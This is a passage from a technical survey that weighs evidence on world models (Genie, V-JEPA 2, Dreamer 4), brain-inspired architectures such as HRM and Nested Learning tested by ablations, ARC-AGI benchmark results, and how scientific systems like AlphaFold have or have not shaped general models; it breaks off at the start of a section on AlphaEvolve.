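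The calculation shows that video is plentiful, but bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, since a minute spent staring at a wall counts for 120 megabytes. LeCun replies that this redundancy is useful, because a learner can only predict data that has some regularity. A bigger problem is that children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of those bytes and still develop general intelligence. Their case suggests that the volume of visual data isn't what matters. It doesn't refute the claim that intelligence needs contact with the physical world, because these children can touch things and move around.

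LeCun also argues that models which generate one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong and never recovers from a mistake, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work and try another approach, and it became more accurate as its answers grew longer. World models that generate video one frame at a time also accumulate errors, so the argument applies to them too.

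A 2024 experiment described in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) gives evidence that text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of space. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. It gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had not learned a usable map. The same article quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who doubts world models as a solution. She says "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model must contain or whether it would produce general intelligence.

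### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

With Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun also proposes replacing AGI as the goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills, and it would not have to be good at everything at once. They expect a system that specialises in folding proteins to do that better than one that must also fold laundry, because unrelated tasks compete for the same capacity.

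This leads them to world models. Fast learning requires a lot of prior knowledge, which is easiest to get from unlabelled data such as video. A system that can also simulate the results of its actions can plan for a new task without practising it first.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support world models in particular. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is very fast adaptation. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't require a specific design. They also leave open what counts as a useful task, so two laboratories could disagree about whether a system qualifies.

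### Generating the next frame

The most visible world models produce video that responds to a user. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a scene from a text description and then generates it frame by frame, based on the user's movements and the earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model runs at 24 frames a second and can remember details from up to a minute earlier, so if the user looks away from a building and then back, the same trees should still be beside it.

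One common way to generate frames is flow matching. During training, a program mixes a real frame $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the frame:

$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1,\qquad L=\lVert f(x_\tau,\tau)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the real frame in the mixture and $f$ is the network. Take a single pixel with a true brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.2. Halfway between them, the network receives 0.5 and should output 0.6, the difference between the true brightness and the noise. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise and adds a fraction of the network's output at each step. Four steps, each adding a quarter of 0.6, would raise this pixel from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. In a world model, the network also receives the earlier frames and the latest action, so the new frame depends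 on what the user does.

DeepMind wants these worlds mainly to train agents. Its XLand agents had learned quickly within one family of simulated tasks, but people had to build the simulator. Genie could in principle generate street signs, kitchens and anything else that appears in video. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave an existing game-playing agent goals to pursue in Genie 3's worlds, though it could do little more than move around.

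Hadsell, Rivas and Qi's *Genie 4* (October 2026) announced the next version of Genie, with sound and more realistic physics. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, lists limits that matter for training: objects can still drift or change, especially in longer sessions, and a session lasts only about a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. Genie 4 also relies on Gemini models for reasoning, using them to plan events and keep the world coherent, whereas the physical-world argument is that language models need help from world models.

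### Predicting a representation instead

LeCun thinks that generating every pixel wastes effort on details nobody can predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. The program hides patches of a clip, and the network predicts a description of the missing parts in its own internal numbers:

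$$L=\lVert P(\Delta, E(x))-\text{sg}(\bar E(y))\rVert_1$$

The encoder $E$ turns the visible patches $x$ into lists of numbers. $P$ predicts the lists for the hidden parts, using $\Delta$, which gives the positions of those parts. The target $\bar E(y)$ is the output of a second encoder applied to the full clip $y$.

If the encoder turned every video into the same list, the prediction would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. Assran and colleagues guard against this by making $\bar E$ a slowly updated average of past versions of $E$. The "sg" (stop-gradient) stops training from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict.

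To control a robot, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The data carried no rewards and no labels saying whether an attempt had succeeded. The robot then plans from a photograph of the desired result. The program samples many sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and favours those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph:

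$$\text{cost}=\lVert P(\text{actions},\text{current state})-E(\text{goal photograph})\rVert_1$$

It repeats this a few times with new samples near the best ones. It then carries out only the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its target. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an open robot model trained by imitation on over a million robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Avoiding pixels also made planning much faster, at about 16 seconds per movement compared with four minutes for a video-generating model.

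However, researchers had divided the pick-and-place task into stages and supplied a photograph of each. In the separate grasping test, the arm picked up a box in only 25% of trials. V-JEPA 2 had learned enough about cause and effect for short movements, but researchers still had to do the planning that Hassabis wants from a world model. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 offered proofs supporting JEPA's training target, but also found that current models remain brittle.

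### Dreamer 4: practising in imagination

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give the clearest demonstration of an agent learning inside a learned model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It could not practise in the game at all. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, in three stages:

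1. The world model learns to predict the next frames of the recordings from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to predict when a task earns a reward.
3. The agent practises by RL in sequences that the world model generates. The real game plays no part.

In the third stage, the agent judges an imagined action with a form of TD learning. Leaving out a term for the end of an episode,

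$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the predicted value, and $R_{t+1}$ is the return from the next step. Suppose the agent has not yet earned a reward, its value estimate is 0.5, and the imagined future turns out to be worth 0.9. With $\gamma=0.997$ and $\lambda=0.95$, $R_t$ is about 0.88. That is better than 0.5, so training makes the action more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to human play, which should also make it harder to exploit mistakes in the model.

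Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 one-hour games in real Minecraft worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had learned to find diamonds from recordings alone. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found them without human data, but it needed 100 million steps of practice in the game itself. Dreamer 4 had some help with planning from a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to get next.

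Hafner and colleagues also compared ways of pre-training an agent before it learned to imitate players. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An agent built on the Minecraft world model did better, even before any imagined practice, although Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computing power. This is good evidence that learning to predict video helps with control. But some of the advantage probably came from the world model's training on Minecraft recordings, since Gemma 3 was trained on data from the web.

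The hope is that robots can get most of this knowledge from video with no record of anyone's actions, which is plentiful on the web. In another test, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all the recordings but included the actions for only 100 hours of them. By one measure of image accuracy, this gave 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. The model could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where its training data was only video. The team also trained the world model on recordings of real robots, and people could then steer a robot in the video it generated to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. But the agent itself learned and played only in Minecraft, where the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds.

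### Video models and agents on new tasks

A Google DeepMind study from September 2025, *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, tested whether a video generator could do tasks it had not been trained for, as GPT-3 had done with text. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and treated the video it produced as the answer. They generated 18,384 videos covering 62 kinds of task, and scored seven more kinds numerically. Veo 3 could, for example, outline objects or move a red circle through a maze to the exit.

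Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. That is rapid progress, but a model could reach 78% this way while succeeding on as few as 14% of individual attempts. Veo also passes its instructions through a language model, which may solve some puzzles before the video is generated. The researchers checked that Gemini could not reliably solve the key visual tasks from the picture alone. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 when it was given small mazes as text. The way a problem is presented seems to matter as much as whether the model learned from video.

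SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games held out of training, including ASKA, a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 did better in these games than the first SIMA, but much worse than in the games it had trained on. It could also improve in a new game without human demonstrations, by attempting tasks that Gemini set and scored. These results show transfer to new environments, but SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, so much of its breadth probably came from pre-training on text and images.

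### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Current robot models mostly follow RT-2, which added robot movements to a model already trained on images and text. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested one of these, π0.5, by having it clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It could put dishes in a sink or make a bed, but it often made mistakes. Its performance in new homes improved as the number of places in its training data grew. With about 100 places, it came close to the performance of a version trained in the test homes.

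Only about 400 hours of π0.5's training data showed mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest included data from other robots and the web. Removing the data from other robots hurt performance generally, while removing the web data mainly made π0.5 worse at recognising new kinds of object. Robots therefore gain a lot from data that has little to do with their own movements. π0.5 also chooses its actions without simulating their results, so even a fairly versatile robot doesn't need an explicit world model.

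Robots are still far behind people. Hassabis said in January 2026 that AI was "still way off" the physical skill of elite athletes. Google DeepMind has begun to combine Genie 4 with its robot models, but calls this an early application.

### Where physical understanding fails

A realistic video doesn't prove that the model that made it understands physics. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulations of simple shapes moving under known physical laws. The models predicted familiar kinds of movement almost perfectly but failed at new speeds and sizes, and more data didn't fix this. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square. It had apparently matched the new scene to the most similar training example, with colour counting for more than shape.

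Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, shows a model the beginning of a real event, such as a collision, and compares the model's continuation with what happened. A score of 100 would mean that the continuation differs from the real recording no more than two recordings of the same event differ from each other. The best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos but had one of the lowest scores. These scores are out of date because the models tested are older than Veo 3 and Genie 4, but newer models may still make realistic videos that get the physics wrong.

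JEPA's results are mixed too. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible (an object might vanish behind a screen), and measured which video produced the larger prediction error. On one benchmark, the original V-JEPA had a larger error for the impossible video 98% of the time, while a model that predicted pixels was close to chance. This is the best evidence for LeCun's design. A few months later Meta released a harder version of the benchmark, IntPhys 2, with more complex scenes. People got nearly everything right, but most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

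### Needed for robots, or for reasoning?

The main evidence against the physical-world argument is that models trained mostly on text and code, and then with RL, have produced the strongest results in mathematics and programming, including new proofs. DeepSeek's R1 is a particularly clear case because it had no training on images at all. Hassabis himself told Kantrowitz that Anthropic makes no world models and is "very, very good" at coding and language. (Its Claude models can read images, but they don't generate video.)

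Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Hassabis includes physical skill in AGI, so by his definition a system that can't control a body is not an AGI, however well it reasons. Morris and colleagues' Levels scheme counts only cognitive tasks, so world models matter there only if they improve thinking.

Few experiments separate the two. Dreamer 4's comparison with Gemma shows only that video prediction helps with control. *More Than Seeing* is more relevant because it found that training on images improved spatial reasoning in words but left general language scores almost unchanged. This supports a limited version of the argument, in which perception helps with spatial problems but is unnecessary for most others.

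The experiment used still images and models with at most 3 billion active parameters, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from video and action. A better test would train two large models on the same text with the same RL, teach only one of them to predict the results of actions in video, and compare them on long planning tasks described in words, with no robot involved. If Hassabis is right about planning, the model trained on video should do clearly better.

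## 2024–2026: Brain-inspired architectures put to the test

Hassabis thinks current AI may lack more than a world model. In the same January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, he said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. His candidates included continual learning, better long-term planning, and a memory that, like the brain's, keeps what is important instead of storing everything. A US National Science Foundation workshop on NeuroAI (AI that draws on neuroscience) in August 2025 also discussed contact with the physical world and energy use.

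Four of the gaps between current models and brains concern memory, learning and energy:

- Lasting memory: a language model can use what is in its prompt, but it loses this when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.
- Continual learning: developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, and elastic weight consolidation and continual backpropagation are only partial remedies.
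- Learning from few examples: a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. The pre-training data for DeepSeek's R1 contained roughly 150,000 times as many tokens.
- Low energy use: a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700.

These gaps are real, but they don't show that copying the brain is the best way to close them. Ablations are a better guide, and researchers have run the most thorough ones on the 2025 Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

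### The ARC-AGI puzzles

HRM became famous for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that loose shapes fall to the bottom, or that the largest shape changes colour. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

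The puzzles need no specialised knowledge, but they aren't trivial for people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average online worker solved 77% of the public test puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has rules with more steps, and the average person scored 60%.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

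Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that different parts of the brain work at different speeds. Higher areas combine information over longer periods and guide the faster areas below them. HRM copies this with two modules, each a small transformer that reuses its own output:

$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\ \text{at every step},\qquad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)\ \text{at every } T\text{th step}$$

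Here $x$ is the puzzle, and $z_L$ and $z_H$ are the states of the fast and slow modules. With $T=2$, the slow module updates once after every two fast updates. Wang and colleagues intended the slow module to set the overall strategy and the fast one to work out the details. Each slow update also gives the fast module a new problem, which stops it from settling on an answer too early.

After a few cycles, HRM produces an answer. It can then feed its state back in to refine the answer, up to 16 times in the standard setting. It learns when to stop through Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for stopping on a correct answer.

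Networks that reuse their output are usually trained by tracing errors back through every step, which requires storing every step. Wang and colleagues thought the brain was unlikely to do this, so they trained HRM by tracing errors only through the last update of each module.

HRM had no pre-training and has 27 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in many language models. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. HRM also solved extremely hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, while the language models they tested solved none.

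They then looked for a resemblance to real brains using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in direction $i$. Equal variation in four directions gives a ratio of 4, while variations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give about 1.2. In the trained HRM, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. Higher areas of a mouse's cortex also have higher ratios than lower areas, by a factor of about 2.25. An untrained HRM had no such difference between its modules, so training had produced it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A network can develop a brain-like pattern without needing it to solve Sudoku.

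### What happened without the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested HRM on hidden ones. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The first score is impressive for such a small network, and the drop from the public puzzles was too small to suggest that HRM had simply overfitted to them. ARC Prize did not consider the 2% score meaningful progress.

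The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM more than doubled the score of a transformer. But their comparison added the two modules and the learned stopping procedure at the same time, so it couldn't show which had helped. ARC Prize's tests point to the outer loop, in which the network revises its answer. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. The loop mattered most during training. A network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both answered in a single pass.

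ARC Prize also clarified that HRM's "1,000 training examples" were 960 puzzles, each used in up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions. The training data included the example pairs from the 400 puzzles on which HRM would be tested. This was fair, because the test answers stayed hidden and a person sees the same examples. But HRM learned each puzzle's rule slowly, by changing its weights. It also identified each puzzle by a label, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose label had not appeared in training.

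Training HRM on only the 400 test puzzles, without the other 560, lowered its score from 41% to 31%. Training on other puzzles therefore helped only modestly, and HRM gained most of its ability by fitting the particular puzzles it had to solve, whereas a person can work out the rule from three examples.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the hierarchy. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight, so the total depth stayed the same. The simpler network did as well or slightly better, and finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also point out that the training shortcut closely resembles how image generators learn to remove noise, so an engineer could have arrived at it without thinking about brains.

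### Repetition without a brain-like hierarchy

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) kept HRM's repeated revision but dropped the biological argument. A single small network updates a scratchpad several times, uses it to revise its answer, then repeats both steps. ARC Prize reports that TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM.

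Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, tested repetition more directly. They compared networks that used the same total amount of computation on ARC-AGI-1:

| Network | Relative number of parameters | Relative computation | Correct with one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 different layers, each used once | 32 | 32 | 23.75% |
| 4 layers, each used 8 times | 4 | 32 | 40.0% |

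Reusing layers was clearly better than adding new ones. This makes sense for puzzles that require repeating the same operation, because a network with shared layers needs to learn the operation only once. The finished model, the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), added a small convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, and scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

Gao and colleagues also varied how many of the network's eight repetitions the training traced errors back through. Tracing them through only the last repetition gave a score of 22.5%, compared with 39.5% for the last five. Their network was different from HRM, but the result suggests that a restriction chosen partly for biological plausibility can substantially lower performance.

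Repetition is one of the three brain principles that Wang and colleagues listed, alongside hierarchy and different timescales, so one of the three arguably held up. This is weak evidence for neuroscience as a guide, because the Universal Transformer had already combined repeated layers with a learned stopping rule in 2018. Repetition may also not be essential for scores at HRM's level. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, with neither of HRM's two modules, that was trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half for 67 cents.

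### General models on the same puzzles

HRM's lead over large language models did not last. The comparison below covers the best-known small networks and two general models, with the cost per puzzle where available. Vahdati and colleagues collected the general models' scores in February 2026.

| System | Main training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | about 1,000 puzzles | 32% ($1.48) | 2% ($1.68) |
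| TRM | puzzles only | 45% | 8% |
| URM | puzzles only | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | very large general data | 93.0% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | very large general data | 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |

The scores don't all come from the same set of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The costs aren't quite comparable either, because HRM's includes all of its training while the general models' costs leave out pre-training. Still, for someone who only wants puzzles solved, Opus 4.6 cost 40 cents more per puzzle than HRM and solved nearly three times as many.

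The small networks look much better if the goal is to learn from little data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may have already seen many similar patterns. But other systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner reached 91.25%, and that a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

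*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs a compressed language model with 176 billion parameters on four modest graphics processors. Several agents write programs that might produce the right grids, test them on the examples, and pass them to another agent for revision. Like HRM, this system improves by revising its work, but it does so with written programs and a pre-trained model. Frieder attributes the score to many separate engineering choices.

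### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory argument

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, comes closer to testing the abilities that brains are supposed to have and models to lack. It consists of small games with no instructions. The agent must work out what its actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need on their first try. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

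The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, as The Decoder reported, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Some of the low scores had a mundane cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did three times as well when the software kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The same kind of change made a large difference to later models:

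| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, 81.2%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's full test at $26,000 with the standard software and $19,000 with the other software. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and described the games to itself in a shorthand of logical rules.

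These results seriously weaken the claim that exploring and learning new rules require a brain-like architecture. A pre-trained transformer can do both if it can refer back to what it has worked out. Frieder's agents similarly save confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. However, this memory only has to last for one game, so it doesn't show that a model could keep learning a job for years.

### Nested Learning

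Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in 2025, is an attempt to build that longer memory into the weights. They compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new lasting memories. Similarly, a transformer's attention responds to every new token, but its weights stay fixed after training, and no part of it updates at a rate in between.

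Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap with blocks of weights that keep changing at different speeds, an idea they relate to the different frequencies of brain waves. In simplified form, block $\ell$ updates after every $C_\ell$ tokens:

$$\theta_\ell\leftarrow\theta_\ell-\eta_\ell\sum_{t=i-C_\ell+1}^{i}\nabla L_\ell(\theta_\ell;x_t)\qquad\text{when } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell$$

where $\theta_\ell$ stands for the block's weights, $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, and $L_\ell$ is the block's own loss. Suppose three blocks update every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. While the model reads 100,000 tokens, the first block changes 10,000 times, the second 100 times and the third once. A detail from one page affects the first block almost immediately, and later pages soon overwrite it. A theme that runs through the whole text pushes the third block in a consistent direction, so it should last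 much longer. This resembles the fast hippocampus and slow cortex of complementary learning systems theory, but with as many speeds as the designer wants.

"Nested" refers to the view that each block solves its own learning problem inside a slower one. Behrouz and colleagues extend this view to the training algorithm itself. For example, they treat the running average of recent gradients, which many versions of gradient descent keep, as another memory.

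Google researchers tested the idea in a model called Hope. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3% for a transformer. But Titans, the earlier Google design with a learned memory that Hope builds on, had already scored 56.8%, so Hope's new parts account for only 0.4 points of its 4.9-point lead over the transformer.

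A later set of tests is more relevant because, unlike those, it measures continual learning. In one, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model learning from its prompt did much worse than when it learned each language separately, while versions of Hope with more memory levels kept more of what they had learned. This is the right kind of experiment, but the models were small by current standards and the results come from the team that designed the method. Outside programmers have written their own versions of Hope, but replicating the results would require training Hope and its rivals at the original scale and getting the same ranking.

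### Spiking networks

Spiking networks are mainly an attempt to match the brain's energy use. An ordinary artificial neuron sends a number at every step. A spiking neuron adds up its input and sends a brief pulse only when the total reaches a threshold:

$$v\leftarrow\lambda v+\text{input},\qquad\text{spike and reset } v \text{ to } 0 \text{ if } v\ge 1$$

With $\lambda=0.9$ and an input of 0.4 at each step, $v$ goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires on the third step. In the first two steps, it sends nothing for the neurons it connects to to process. This saves energy on a chip designed for spikes, but an ordinary graphics processor still does most of the computation.

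In 2025, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, which used spiking neurons in language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The smaller model began replying to a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as a standard model, mostly because it used a form of attention that takes less computation and doesn't need spikes. The team built SpikingBrain by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so most of its knowledge came from an ordinary transformer. SpikingBrain shows that a spiking model can keep much of that transformer's ability, but not that spikes add to it.

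### Copying a brain's wiring

A more literal approach starts from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation using very simple neurons of a single kind. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, trained it to detect motion, and found that many of its units behaved like the corresponding real neurons.

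This is strong evidence that wiring reveals a lot about function, and it makes connectomes very useful to biologists. But it demonstrates only parts of a fly's behaviour, which conventional programs can already match. Whole-brain emulation, which attempts to reproduce an entire brain in a computer, would in principle produce general intelligence if it worked for a human. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Small nervous systems have also been hard to emulate. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but decades later they still hadn't been able to simulate the worm's full behaviour from its wiring diagram. The diagram leaves out how strong many connections are, how chemicals spreading through the brain alter them, and how they change with experience.

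### How much of the brain survived

Brain-inspired work from these years has done poorly in ablations. HRM's hierarchy contributed little, and its biologically motivated training shortcut may have hurt its performance. Repeated revision helped, but AI researchers already had that technique. Nested Learning more plausibly takes something specific from neuroscience, the idea of memories that change at many speeds. It still needs an independent ablation like HRM's, in which outside researchers give every block the same update speed and check whether the model forgets more.

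Supporters of the approach can reply that none of these experiments copied the most important thing about the brain, its learning rules, because those rules are still mostly unknown. Steven Byrnes, for instance, expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has worked out. On this view, HRM's failure is weak evidence against such an algorithm, because HRM copied only the brain's rough layout and learned by ordinary gradient descent.

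That is a fair reply about HRM. People learn from far less data than any leading model, so a better learning method must exist, and the brain is an obvious place to look for it. But the reply also undercuts much of the practical case for neuroscience, which was that engineers could study an existing brain instead of searching blindly. Until biologists find the brain's learning rule, engineers still have to guess which of its features matter, and their recent guesses have done no better than ordinary engineering.

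## 2022–2026: Scientific systems and general models

Brain research is one way science can help build general AI. AI systems that succeed at science could also help, if something from that success carries over to general models, but so far little has. AlphaFold has had almost no documented influence on the design of general models, and the clearest measured gain from any system of this kind is a cut of about 1% in the training time of Google's Gemini. General models have had a much larger effect on scientific AI. They overtook specialised models at competition mathematics in 2025, and by late 2026 they were doing parts of protein design.

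Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, calls the first direction "Science for AI", to distinguish it from the more familiar "AI for Science". It could work through four channels:

- Methods: developers of general models reuse part of a scientific system's design.
- Tools: the system speeds up AI development.
- Skills: a model trained on scientific data gets better at unrelated tasks.
- Money, people and credibility: a success in science attracts support for building general models.

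### What general models took from AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 used attention and fill-in-the-blank training, two techniques from language models. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, used a technique from image generators. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2 as predicting a static snapshot of a protein. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein fits together with another protein, DNA, RNA or a small molecule such as a drug.

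Josh Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the design in *Nature*. They kept the table of pairs and its triangle updates, gave the related sequences a smaller role, and replaced the structure module with diffusion. In training, a program takes a known structure and displaces every atom at random, and the network learns to put the atoms back:

$$L=\lVert D(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma)-x\rVert^2$$

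Here $x$ holds the true positions of the atoms, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size and $D$ is the network. The full loss also aligns the predicted and true structures and gives some atoms more weight. With $\sigma=8$ and a noise value of 0.5, an atom that belongs at 3 Å along one axis appears at 7 Å, and the network should return 3. The network learns details such as bond lengths from small displacements and overall shape from large ones. To predict a new structure, it starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the noise in many steps.

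Diffusion let AlphaFold 3 model more kinds of molecules than AlphaFold 2, whose rigid backbone triangles only made sense for proteins. A diffusion network can move any atom in the same way. Abramson's team also stopped building 3D rotation into the part of the network that generates structures and trained it on randomly rotated copies instead. On a test of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position about 76% of the time. Vina, a standard program for this job, did so about 52% of the time, even though it was given the protein's real structure.

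The new method also causes AlphaFold 3 to sometimes generate plausible but false detail, as image generators do, by showing orderly structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this problem by training AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model, which show those parts as loose strands.

General models seem to use hardly any techniques from AlphaFold. DeepSeek published the design of R1 in detail, and it has none of AlphaFold's distinctive parts. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. AlphaFold's triangle updates combine every pair of pieces with every possible third piece, so a protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a billion combinations per update. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would need $10^{15}$, compared with $10^{10}$ for ordinary attention. AlphaFold's recycling resembles the repeated revision in HRM and its successors, but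 the Universal Transformer had used that idea two years before AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2 may have influenced OpenAI's and Google's models in ways outsiders can't see, because the companies publish little about how they design them. Its known influence is on other biology programs. For example, David Baker's group built the structure predictor RoseTTAFold after seeing AlphaFold 2's results, then adapted it into RFdiffusion (2023), which designs new proteins.

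### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

The tools channel has a better case. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves computer programs by something like natural selection. A user describes the problem, supplies a simple first program, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

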